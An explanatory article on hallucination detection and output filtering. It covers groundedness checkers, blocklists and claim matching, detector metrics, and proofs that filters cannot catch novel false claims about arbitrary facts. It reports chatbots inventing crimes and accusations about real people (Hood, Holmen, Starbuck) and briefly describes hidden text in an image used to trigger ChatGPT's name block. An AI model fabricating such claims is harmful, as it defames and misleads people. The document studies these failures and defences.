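# Why filters trained on specific false claims miss new hallucinations, and the limits of output filtering for factual accuracy

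## What hallucinations are and how an output filter works

A language model generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns the patterns of language from a very large body of writing, and its text is usually fluent whether or not it is true. A hallucination is a plausible statement by a language model that is false or, if the model was given a source text, not supported by it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

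Newer models make some of these errors less often, but not others. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that checks models' answers against artificial worlds where every fact is recorded, found that the leading models were nearly perfect at reporting what they could observe directly. They still made errors when a question depended on earlier observations or on the consequences of an action.

One response to hallucinations is to check the model's output without changing the model. An output filter scores the output after generation, then passes, blocks, edits or flags it. The part that produces the score is the detector. The distinction matters because the same detector can be used in a filter that deletes sentences or in one that only writes to a log.

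### True of the world, or supported by a source

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the meaning of "hallucination" has changed. In machine translation, it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers working on summaries then used it for any content that the document did not support, even if the content was true. Once people began asking models questions without attaching a document, it came to mean content that is false about the world. Researchers still use both of these later tests, which they call faithfulness (whether the source supports the content) and factuality (whether the content is true).

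Liu and colleagues give an example in which whether an answer is true differs from whether it agrees with its source. A model receives the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and is asked where Holmes lives. If it answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address, the answer is true but contradicts the passage. If it answers "221B Baker Street", the passage supports the answer, but no such man ever lived there. They propose first specifying the reference for judging outputs and a rule for which source takes precedence in a conflict. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that reference. A claim that the reference cannot settle counts as unknown. Commercial checkers tend to be stricter. For example, a filter from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, treats any new information as ungrounded, according to its documentation,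 *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower definition of hallucination, limited to output that conflicts with the model's training data or its input. Under this definition, a model that repeats a falsehood common in its training data is wrong but has not hallucinated. The distinction is useful for repairing a model but matters much less for filtering, because the falsehood misleads the reader wherever it came from.

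In practice, many AI-written answers are correct but not fully supported by the sources they cite. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports a test of 1,609 of the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. It found that 91% contained the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by the pages they cited. The two figures are not fully comparable, because graders checked only the answer to the question for correctness but checked every claim in the summary for support. Other AI models did most of the grading, and Google objected that the test questions contained errors and did not resemble real searches. Still, grading errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 52 percentage points.

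The opposite failure also occurs, when a source fully supports a false claim. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprinted New York Times article, reports that the podcast host Thomas Germain published a blog post naming himself the winner of a South Dakota hot-dog-eating championship that never took place. A day later, Google's summary ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited his victory.

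### From output to action

An output filter first splits the output into claims. Google Cloud's checker, documented in *Check grounding with RAG*, treats each sentence as one claim and skips sentences that assert nothing, such as "Here is what I found". This is fast but coarse, because a half-right sentence such as "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet", about the film *Titanic*, counts as wholly ungrounded. HallDetect, the system described in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026), splits more finely. It uses a small language model to break a response into single assertions, and instructs the model to copy the wording exactly so that it does not correct errors while splitting. Each assertion also has to make sense by itself, because nobody can check "It was released in 1997" without knowing what "it" is. *Distill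 and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) includes this requirement among its criteria for a good split.

HallDetect then scores each claim using entailment, the relation in which one text, if true, makes another text true. It divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives at most 31 passages of different lengths. For each passage, a classifier estimates the probabilities that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. The claim's score is the highest entailment probability from any passage minus the highest contradiction probability from any passage. If those two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, the claim scores 0.90. A claim that the source doesn't address scores close to zero.

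HallDetect then combines the claim scores into one score for the response. It subtracts their geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores) from one, so a high result means a likely hallucination. Three claims scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give about 0.45. If any claim scores zero or less, the response scores 1, however well the source supports the rest. Oukelmoun and colleagues chose this rule for auditing, where one false statement can spoil a document. Google's checker uses a milder rule, and its overall score roughly follows the share of claims with support.

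A threshold turns the score into a decision. HallDetect flags a response above 0.5, so the three claims just described would pass. Many commercial products score support instead of error, so a low score indicates a problem. In AWS's example, the filter blocks every response that scores below 0.7 for grounding. Raising that threshold blocks more hallucinations but also more good answers. The right threshold can't be calculated until someone decides how bad each kind of mistake is. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for assigning responsibility in applications that use language models, therefore treats the choice as an accountability decision and requires a record of the reasons.

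The last step is to act on the detection result. AWS lets the operator block a response or only receive the result. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a filter that can also edit. Given a source that dates the Battle of Hastings to 1066, it changes "1065" in the output to "1066". In Microsoft's procedure, when the detector finds an ungrounded sentence, a language model compares it with the source, rewrites it if some of its content comes from there, and may remove it if none does. Editing makes the source's accuracy more important, because a misprint in the source would lead the same filter to change a correct date to a wrong one. Microsoft advises its customers to keep their sources accurate and up to date.

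### What the detector receives

Detectors differ most in their input. The simplest ones receive only the claim. They may check it against a list of known falsehoods or apply a classifier trained on true and false statements. Either way, they can judge the claim only by its wording or by facts the classifier stored in training. The wording of "Kalai's birthday is 15 June", for example, does not show that the claim is false.

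HallDetect and the Google, AWS and Microsoft products give the detector a claim and a source text. The user may supply the text, or the system may split the output into claims and then search Wikipedia or the open web for it. Such a detector can check whether the text supports the claim but not whether the text is true, so the claim about Germain's championship would pass.

Other detectors use the claim together with the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network's layers as it generates text. One such detector is a probe, a small classifier trained on those numbers. These detectors require access to the inside of the model, which the operator of a closed commercial system does not normally have. Some methods need only the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words.

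A filter can also ask the model the same question again and compare the claim with the new answers. *LAAF* gives an example in which ten answers to a clinical question fall into groups of seven, two and one by meaning. Their entropy, a measure of spread, is 0.80, compared with 0 if all the answers agreed and about 1.10 for an even three-way split. This method would easily catch Kalai's three birthdays. But samples can also agree fairly well on something false. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 in ten trials how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time, though the correct answer is 1.

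That weakness is general. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) examined several detectors that use no outside knowledge and found that their scores were much better at tracking whether a model's answer stayed the same across differently worded prompts than whether it was correct. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the resulting blind spot as being "confidently wrong", where the model has learned a common falsehood and repeats it with no sign of doubt. A probe trained on true and false labels might detect something other than confidence. Still, a filter's input limits what it can detect, however its threshold is tuned, and a filter that has to catch confident falsehoods needs evidence from outside the model.

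### Measuring a detector

In this example, an output filter gives invented scores to ten claims about *Titanic*, four of which are false. A higher score means a claim is more likely to be false, and the filter flags every claim that scores above 0.5.

| Claim | In fact | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brad Pitt starred in it | False | 0.92 | Yes |
| It came out in 1975 | False | 0.81 | Yes |
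| It had fourteen Oscar nominations | True | 0.62 | Yes |
| It concerns a sinking in 1921 | False | 0.55 | Yes |
| It won eleven Oscars | True | 0.52 | Yes |
| It won nine Oscars | False | 0.40 | No |
| It concerns a sinking in 1912 | True | 0.38 | No |
| It came out in 1997 | True | 0.15 | No |
| Kate Winslet starred in it | True | 0.10 | No |
| James Cameron directed it | True | 0.05 | No |

Recall is the share of false claims that the filter catches (three of four, or 75%). The false alarm rate is the share of true claims that it flags (two of six, or 33%). Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false (three of five, or 60%), and it falls as false claims become rarer.

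All three numbers change with the threshold. At 0.6, the filter catches two of the four false claims and flags one true claim. At 0.3, it catches all four but flags half of the true claims.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random false claim above a random true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In the table, the false claim scores higher in 21 of the 24 possible pairs of one false and one true claim, so the AUROC is 0.875.

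Real detectors often do worse than that. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets. On answers from one small model in Llama, Meta's family of open models, three groups of detectors each averaged about 0.66: those that used only text, those that used probabilities and those that used internal activations. Two methods that read internal activations scored 0.75 and 0.57. Access to more evidence raised the best scores, but a poor method could fail to benefit from it.

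### Training data, distribution shift and novelty

Many detectors learn from training data, which are statements or answers labelled to show which are hallucinations. Developers hold back other labelled examples, called test data, to measure how well the detector works. Li and colleagues used 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing, with the same proportion of hallucinations in each part. This kind of split measures how well a detector does on more examples of the same kind.

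Distribution shift is a difference in kind between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), which covers the neighbouring problem of telling machine-written text from human writing, warns that good scores without a shift are weak evidence of good performance with one. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for hallucinations. Critic, a detector trained on dialogue, scored between 0.74 and 0.83 on three sets of dialogue data, using a measure that combines precision and recall. On two sets from another benchmark, it scored 0.49 and 0.53, about what guessing would give.

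How much a detector's performance drops on new data depends on what has changed. *CHORD* (2026) found that ordinary trained detectors kept an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68 on an unfamiliar benchmark when the answers came from the same model, but fell to near chance on answers from a different family of models. Some detectors generalize better. *DRIFT* (2026) trained one on a single question-and-answer dataset at a time, and its AUROC on the other datasets mostly stayed between 0.75 and 0.93.

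Novelty is a separate matter, and it comes in degrees. Suppose a filter's list of falsehoods contains "Adam Kalai's birthday is 3 July".

- "Kalai was born on the third of July" is a known false claim in new words.
- "Kalai's birthday is 15 June" is a new false claim about a known subject. In a year of 365 days there are 363 wrong dates that the list does not contain.
- A wrong birthday for somebody who appears nowhere on the list is a new false claim about a new subject.

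A novel false claim is one that does not appear in the filter's list or training data, either verbatim or reworded. By this definition, 15 June and the stranger's birthday are novel, but the third of July is not. A novel claim can occur without any distribution shift. A wrong birthday for a new person has the same form, length and topic as the wrong birthdays in the training data, so a detector can do well on every measure of familiarity and still contain no information about that person.

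## Lists of known false claims and how they are matched

The simplest output filter is a blocklist. People record claims that have turned out to be false, and the filter blocks any output that repeats one. This depends on claim matching, or deciding whether a new statement has the same meaning as one on the list. A model can word the same falsehood in many ways, so the matching method determines how many repeats the filter catches and how many true sentences it blocks by mistake.

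### Four ways to match a claim

The most basic filter searches each output for the exact words of a listed false claim. This search is fast, and anyone can see why the filter blocked something. But it misses paraphrases and can block true sentences. For example, one of the wrong dates DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai's birthday was 3 July. A filter that lists "Adam Kalai's birthday is 3 July" misses "Kalai was born on the third of July", and it blocks the true sentence "It is false that Adam Kalai's birthday is 3 July" because it contains the entry.

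A filter can instead block every output that contains the name "Adam Kalai". This catches any wrong birthday, listed or not, in a sentence that names him. It misses "The lead author of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* was born on 3 July". It also blocks "Adam Kalai's birthday is in autumn", which is true.

Matching by meaning usually starts with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The filter compares the embeddings of a sentence and a listed claim by treating them as arrows and taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common. The sentence counts as a match if the cosine is above a threshold. *PaperTrail* (2026), a system that links answers about research papers to their evidence,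 used a threshold of 0.9 when comparing claims, so that claims on the same topic would match only if they meant nearly the same thing.

A threshold that high could easily miss "Kalai blows out his candles the day before American Independence Day", because it shares few words with the entry. The filter might also block "Adam Kalai's birthday is not 3 July", which denies the claim but uses almost all the same words. Lowering the threshold catches more rewordings but makes the filter more likely to block the correct answer, because a sentence giving Kalai's real birthday differs from the entry only in the date.

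The most exact way to match an output against a blocklist is to test whether the output entails a listed falsehood, whereas the filters in the previous section tested whether a source entails the output. This handles negation and most rewordings, but it can miss "Kalai shares a birthday with Franz Kafka", because the match depends on the outside fact that Kafka was born on 3 July. If the list is accurate, entailment in principle never blocks a true sentence, since any sentence that entails a falsehood is itself false. But a filter that splits outputs into short claims before comparing them might reduce the true sentence "DeepSeek-V3 gave Adam Kalai's birthday as 3 July" to "Adam Kalai's birthday is 3 July" and block it.

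### Blocking a name or a question

OpenAI has used name matching in ChatGPT. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off any conversation involving the name "David Mayer", and soon found other names with the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. ChatGPT answered any question about them with "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat.

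The block on Hood probably came first. ChatGPT stated that Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery, but he was the whistleblower who exposed the misconduct. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica's reporters ran into the block on his name a few months later. Turley, an American law professor, also wrote in April 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment accusation against him and cited a Washington Post article that never existed.

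404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the block held even when users asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. Only the answer would contain the name, so the filter was probably checking the output. The same names caused no errors in the interface that OpenAI sells to software developers, so OpenAI had apparently added the filter to ChatGPT without changing the underlying model.

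OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, but it did not explain how it chose the other names. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* argues that the explanations for those are mostly guesswork. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using European privacy law to make OpenAI delete his data. Zittrain, a Harvard professor, had neither threatened to sue nor asked for a block. Turley told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him. Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, but ChatGPT could still name him.

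Blocking Hood's name stopped ChatGPT from repeating the bribery claim about him and from producing any new falsehood that named him, but it also stopped ChatGPT from saying that he was a whistleblower. A name block also affects other people with the same name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. Outsiders can also trigger a block on purpose. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, hid Mayer's name in faint type in an image of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image.

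OpenAI described a similar trade-off to a public figure who asked it to correct his date of birth, which ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI said it could not correct the data. It said it could filter or block data on certain prompts, such as those with his name, but only by blocking all information about him. The privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority because EU law requires personal data to be accurate. Max Schrems, noyb's Austrian founder, confirmed in Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) that he was the public figure.

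noyb's second complaint, in March 2025, concerned a far worse falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his children and received a 21-year sentence. The story got his home town and the number and sex of his children right. ChatGPT later stopped repeating it, but noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) attributes this to ChatGPT's new practice of searching the web when a user asks who somebody is. heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* also reports that the story no longer appeared, and notes noyb's suspicion that the data behind it was still in the model.

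In January 2026, after a Guardian investigation, Google removed its AI summaries for the search "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and for a nearly identical one about liver function tests. The summaries had listed numbers without allowing for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* reports that searches for "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" still produced summaries, and that Google said it was reviewing them. Those summaries were also gone within hours, according to TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026).

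Google did not explain how it made the removals, but blocking questions by their exact wording would produce this pattern. Such a block also removes any correct information in the answer. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026), Google said its clinicians found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate".

### Blocking only the false statement

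A narrower filter would block the falsehood without blocking the person's name. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, proposed one in 2023 in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. Under American libel law, a publisher can be liable for a defamatory statement if it knows that the statement is false or recklessly disregards that possibility. An AI company is unlikely to know in advance what its model will make up about a particular person, but it does know once that person points out the falsehood. Volokh argues that the company must then take reasonable steps to stop the falsehood from coming up again, and that if it does, it should not be liable for knowing defamation.

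The company would write code that checks each output against a table of banned assertions, and would add a row whenever it received notice of another falsehood. In Volokh's example, an AI program had made up a federal prosecution of a man he calls R.R., along with quotations from the press. A search of news databases could show that the quotations did not exist. Volokh would not require the company to investigate real disputes, such as when a model accurately reports a credible source's allegation and the accused person denies it.

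Volokh concedes that the filter might block sentences that mention R.R. without making the false allegation, and that it might miss repeats in subtly different language. He still thinks it worthwhile, mainly because most of the damage comes from people who look up a name to learn the facts. They have no reason to try to get around a filter, and the few people who do try will probably distrust what they find. He also thinks a company whose model does well on the bar exam should have to prove that it can't detect a person's name in a claim about an embezzlement conviction. Bookshops are a precedent, since they can be liable for a libellous book once somebody has told them what is in it.

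Volokh's argument deals well with users who try to evade the filter, but variation in the model's own output is a bigger problem. An ordinary question about R.R. might produce the false claim about the prosecution in new words, which better matching could catch, or a claim about a different crime, which nobody has reported. Volokh's proposal covers only allegations that the company has heard about, so a company could follow it fully while its model continued to generate new false ones.

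### How well matching works

Fact-checkers have studied matching because checking a claim can take hours and they don't want to check the same one twice. In *That is a Known Lie*, Shaar, Babulkov and colleagues (2020) collected 768 pairs from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. Each pair linked a statement from a political debate or speech to a claim PolitiFact had already checked. Simple string matching failed to match 48 of 100 sampled pairs, even when it allowed for some differences. One of the hard pairs linked "Hillary wants to give amnesty" to a check of the claim that Hillary Clinton "wants to have open borders".

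That pair suggests that 48% is too pessimistic for a blocklist. Amnesty and open borders are different policies. PolitiFact's writers linked them because the old article helps readers judge the new statement, but a blocklist should match two statements only if they mean the same thing.

Shaar and colleagues also had software search all 16,636 claims that PolitiFact had checked. When the software compared the new statement with the text of each claim, BM25, a standard word-matching method, put a correct match first 38% of the time, and the best embedding model did so 36% of the time. A method that combined the two, and also used the text of the fact-checking articles, succeeded just over half the time.

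Embeddings have improved since then. *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System* (Vykopal, Hyben et al., 2025) tested newer ones on social media posts in 20 languages. On average, the best model put a correct fact-check among its first ten suggestions for 84% of posts, compared with 62% for BM25. That is useful to a fact-checker, who can look through ten suggestions, but a filter has to decide by itself whether any of them matches the post.

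Small edits to a false claim can also cause embedding-based matching to miss it. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) tested embedding models on the kinds of edits people make when they pass on false claims online, and found that widely used models were highly sensitive to them. Adding a second model to re-sort the candidate matches did not fully solve the problem.

Matching can be very accurate when the task is easier than checking a blocklist. *FactReview* (2026), a system for reviewing scientific papers, first finds pairs of similar claims and then judges whether both express the same proposition under the same conditions. A result that holds only in narrow conditions does not match a broader claim if the missing conditions could change whether it is true. In an audit of 600 pairs, 96.4% of the matches it made were correct, and it found 94.1% of the true matches. However, each search covered claims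 about a single paper rather than thousands of unrelated entries, and the audit included only pairs that the first step had proposed. Still, the result suggests that a careful filter could recognize most rewordings of a claim on its list.

### When the next falsehood is different

Even perfect matching does not help if the model invents a false claim that is not on the list. Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025 over false statements by its AI products. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case. At this stage, a judge must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, so the account below is Starbuck's, and no court has tested it yet. Google does not contend that the statements about him are true.

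Starbuck says he learned in December 2023 that Bard, then Google's chatbot, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist, whom Claims Journal names as Richard Spencer. Bard would also generate arguments for Starbuck's execution if a user asked. He complained on X, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. Google combined Bard with its newer Gemini system in February 2024. The lawsuit concerns 22 later outputs, dated 14 August to 17 October 2025.

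Suppose that in December 2023 Google had put the Spencer claim on a blocklist with a perfect matcher. The filter would have caught none of the 22 outputs. They include fabricated claims that Starbuck had faced accusations of sexual assault and stalking, had lied about serving in the military, and had shot a man in the leg. None mentions Spencer or white supremacism, and none argues for Starbuck's execution. Other entries would have matched more:

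| Entry on the list | Outputs matched, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Starbuck has links to Richard Spencer | 0 |
| Starbuck was involved in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 | 4 |
| Starbuck committed sexual misconduct or faced accusations of it | 9 |
| Any statement that names Starbuck | 22 |

Google could have added the riot entry after the first such output, on 15 August, and the filter would then have blocked the repeats on 20, 21 and 27 August. The two broader entries would have had greater drawbacks. An entry covering nine different accusations might also block an accurate summary of the lawsuit, and a name block would stop the chatbot from saying that Starbuck is a filmmaker.

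It is unclear what Google could have listed before August 2025. Starbuck sent Google's legal department written notices on 31 July and 12 August, but neither side gave them to the court. Adams says the notices may have identified the same 22 statements. A list built from them could have matched every output if they did, but might have matched none if they covered only other falsehoods.

The opinion also contains no evidence that Google was using such a filter, so the case does not show that a blocklist failed. Google argues that manipulative prompts led its AI to "admit" to a deliberate bias against Starbuck, but that argument concerns only the admission. The opinion does not record the prompts that produced the 22 outputs. If someone was pressing the chatbot for accusations, its answers may have varied more than those an ordinary user would get.

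Other false claims do come back. James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative and whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is also suing Google. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that Google falsely stated in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence without parole. He says a Google AI summary repeated the claim in June 2026 and added that he was in Butner, North Carolina. A single entry, "James Keene is serving a life sentence", would match both statements.

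### Estimating how much a list will miss

The operator of a filter can estimate the chance that the next false claim will be new by using the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The operator logs every false claim the model is found to make, including repeats, and counts the claims that appear exactly once. Dividing that count by the total number of log entries gives the approximate chance that the next false claim will not be in the log. If the log has 1,000 entries and 700 are for claims seen only once, the chance is about 70%.

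Treating a random entry from the log as if it had just arrived shows why. Its claim is new only if it appears in none of the other 999 entries, which is true of 700 entries in 1,000.

The algebra gives the same result. Suppose a claim makes up a share *p* of the model's false claims. The chance that it appears exactly once in *N* log entries is *N* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1). Summing this over all possible claims gives the expected number of claims seen once. Dividing by *N* leaves the sum of *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1), which is the chance that the next claim is new after *N* − 1 entries. When the log is long, one more entry barely changes that chance.

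In this example, a blocklist made from the log would catch at most about 30% of the model's next false claims. With a matcher that recognized 94% of repeats, as *FactReview* did in its easier setting, it would catch about 28% (0.94 × 0.30). Improving the matcher could therefore add only about two percentage points. Making the list longer would help slowly, because about 70 of the next 100 false claims would be new and somebody would have to check each one.

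The estimate assumes that the false claims are independent draws from a stream that does not change. A new model, or a news event that leads users to ask about different people, could make new claims more common than the log suggests. Publicity can also distort the log if hundreds of users report the same famous error. The operator also has to log the repeats that the filter blocks, or a claim that comes up every day would appear to have occurred once.

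The result also depends on what counts as the same claim. If only the four riot statements in Starbuck's list count as repeats of one another, 18 of the 22 outputs appear once, which gives an estimate of 82%. If the nine outputs about sexual misconduct also count as one claim, the estimate falls to 41%. Neither number measures how Google's AI behaves in general, because Starbuck chose which outputs to include.

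Blocklists work best for common misconceptions, where few claims appear only once. If only 50 of the 1,000 log entries were for claims seen once, the chance that the next entry was a new claim would be about 5%, and a good matcher could catch most of the rest. Public falsehoods often recur. Shaar and colleagues cite a count of President Trump repeating one claim more than 80 times. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, sells a catalogue of false claims circulating online.

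A list entry also works when a model repeats a misconception so consistently that comparing its answers with one another doesn't reveal the error. Lists work poorly for invented personal details, because every wrong birthday for every person would need its own entry.

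## Why examples of false claims do not show whether a new claim is false

A list blocks only the false claims that people have put on it. A classifier trained on the same claims can score any new claim, so it might seem able to catch falsehoods that nobody has recorded. With some kinds of falsehood it can. With many facts about particular people, places and documents it cannot, and the reason has little to do with the quality of the classifier:

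1. A filter can use only its inputs and what it learned in training.
2. Many facts are arbitrary, which means that one does not follow from others.
3. A novel false claim about an arbitrary fact can look exactly like a true one.
4. So a filter that receives only the claim cannot beat guessing on it, however many other false claims it has learned.

The first premise rules out building a bigger classifier as a remedy. *SIFT* (2026) proves this for a different kind of detector, one that checks whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Such a detector computes a score from observations, so two cases with identical observations get the same score, and any threshold treats them alike. A larger detector or more observations of the same kind cannot separate them.

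### Ten wrong birthdays

Adam Kalai's birthday is one of 365 dates, leaving aside 29 February, and the other 364 are wrong. Suppose a filter has learned ten of the wrong dates, including the three that DeepSeek-V3 gave. If the model's wrong guesses are spread evenly over those 364 dates, the filter catches 10 in 364 of them, or about 2.7%.

The ten wrong dates also barely help in judging the rest, since they raise the chance that any one of the remaining dates is right only from 1 in 365 to 1 in 355. A single true example is far more useful because it rules out all 364 wrong dates, which would otherwise take 364 false examples for every person.

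For a person who does not appear in the training data, the filter's AUROC is exactly 0.5, no matter how many wrong birthdays for other people it was trained on. Suppose the filter scores all 365 dates for this person by any rule, and we pick a true date at random and then a wrong one. For any two dates, such as 4 March and 9 May, either is equally likely to be the true one. If the filter gives 9 May the higher score, it ranks the pair correctly when 9 May is true and incorrectly when 4 March is true. The same goes for every other pair, and ties count as half, so the filter ranks half of the pairs correctly.

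That calculation assumes that birthdays and wrong guesses are both spread evenly across the year. Births vary a little by season, and the assumption is less reliable for guesses because a model can repeat the same wrong date. A list catches whatever share of the wrong answers appears on it, so if 60% of a model's wrong answers about Kalai's birthday were 3 July, a list containing only that date would catch 60% of them.

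A model might also repeat the same wrong birthday for many people. Suppose that 1 January made up 20% of its wrong answers about people who were not in a classifier's training data. The classifier could learn to flag that date, which would catch 20% of the false claims about these people and wrongly flag only about 0.3% of the true ones, for an AUROC of 0.60. This would work only because the classifier had learned a pattern in the model's errors. It would have no information about anyone's actual birthday, and it would lose its advantage if the operator switched to a model without that pattern.

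Models do repeat wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put 4,326 short factual questions to four models. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were not, the system replaced the answer with "I don't know". The published scores give these error rates:

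| Model | Wrong answers before the check | Wrong answers after it | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | About a third |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | About a third |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | About a third |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | About two thirds |

If the models had spread their wrong answers evenly over hundreds of possibilities, almost none would have survived. The survival rate also gives a minimum for what a list could catch, because two answers to a question cannot agree on a falsehood more often than the model gives its most common wrong answer. So if the consistency judgements were accurate, a list of the most common wrong answer to each question would have caught at least a third of the errors. But someone would first have had to ask all 4,326 questions and check the answers, and the list would not help with new questions.

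### Generating true statements requires telling them from false ones

The birthday case is an example of a more general result that relates how often a model generates falsehoods to how well its own probabilities separate true statements from false ones. Kalai and colleagues published the result as a preprint in 2025 and a revised version in Nature in 2026.

The proof starts with a finite set of plausible texts, each of which is either valid or an error. All the training data are valid. The set-up then turns the language model into a classifier and gives it a test. Half of the test consists of valid texts, in the proportions in which they occur in the training distribution. The other half consists of errors picked at random, each equally likely. The classifier accepts a text as valid if the model's probability of generating it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The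 theorem is:

hallucination rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

- The hallucination rate is the chance that a text generated by the model is an error.
- The misclassification rate is the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know".
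- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates texts above the threshold and how often such texts occur in the training distribution. Ordinary pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, pushes δ towards zero, because otherwise scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the fit.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake. The first is accepting an error. That error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the hallucination rate as to the misclassification rate.

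The classifier may also reject valid texts because their probabilities are too low. Valid texts make up half of the test, so doubling this part of the misclassification rate gives the share of the training distribution that lies below the threshold. The model generates texts from below the threshold equally often, to within δ. At most |V| of those texts are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output. The rest of the output from below the threshold is false. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

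The same inequality holds for answers to questions, with |V| and |E| counted per question. Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday, always gives a date, and spreads its guesses evenly. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It misclassifies only the true dates, which gives it a misclassification rate of 50%. Since δ is zero, the hallucination rate must be at least 99.5% by the theorem. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

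### Facts that appear once in the training data

A model's training data omits some birthdays, but it can provide a rough estimate of how many. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for questions whose answers are random and independent of one another, a calibrated model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is the Good–Turing estimate again, applied to true facts in the training data instead of to a log of false claims.

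The exact bound subtracts three corrections from the share of facts seen once. With at least 99% probability, the hallucination rate is no lower than

*s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *s* is the share seen once, *N* is the number of training examples, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With 100 million examples about birthdays and *s* at 20%, the first two corrections come to about two percentage points, so the bound is 18% minus δ. It is close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorizes every answer it meets and guesses evenly on the rest, and its rate in this example would be at most about 20.1%.

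One step of the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also applies to filters. If the answer to a question is not in the training data, the trained classifier cannot depend on it, so the answer can be treated as if it were picked at random after training. Any classifier then has an expected error of one half on that question, in a test that gives the right answer as much weight as all the wrong ones combined. This holds whether the classifier is the model itself or a separate filter, however large it is and however many examples about other people it was trained on.

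A filter with no more information than the model therefore has the same gaps. If the model makes up a date for a person because the true one was missing from its training data, the filter lacks the true date too. The filter could still reject every date for that person, and it would nearly always be right, since 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. But it would also reject the correct date, which amounts to declining to answer the question without distinguishing true answers from false ones.

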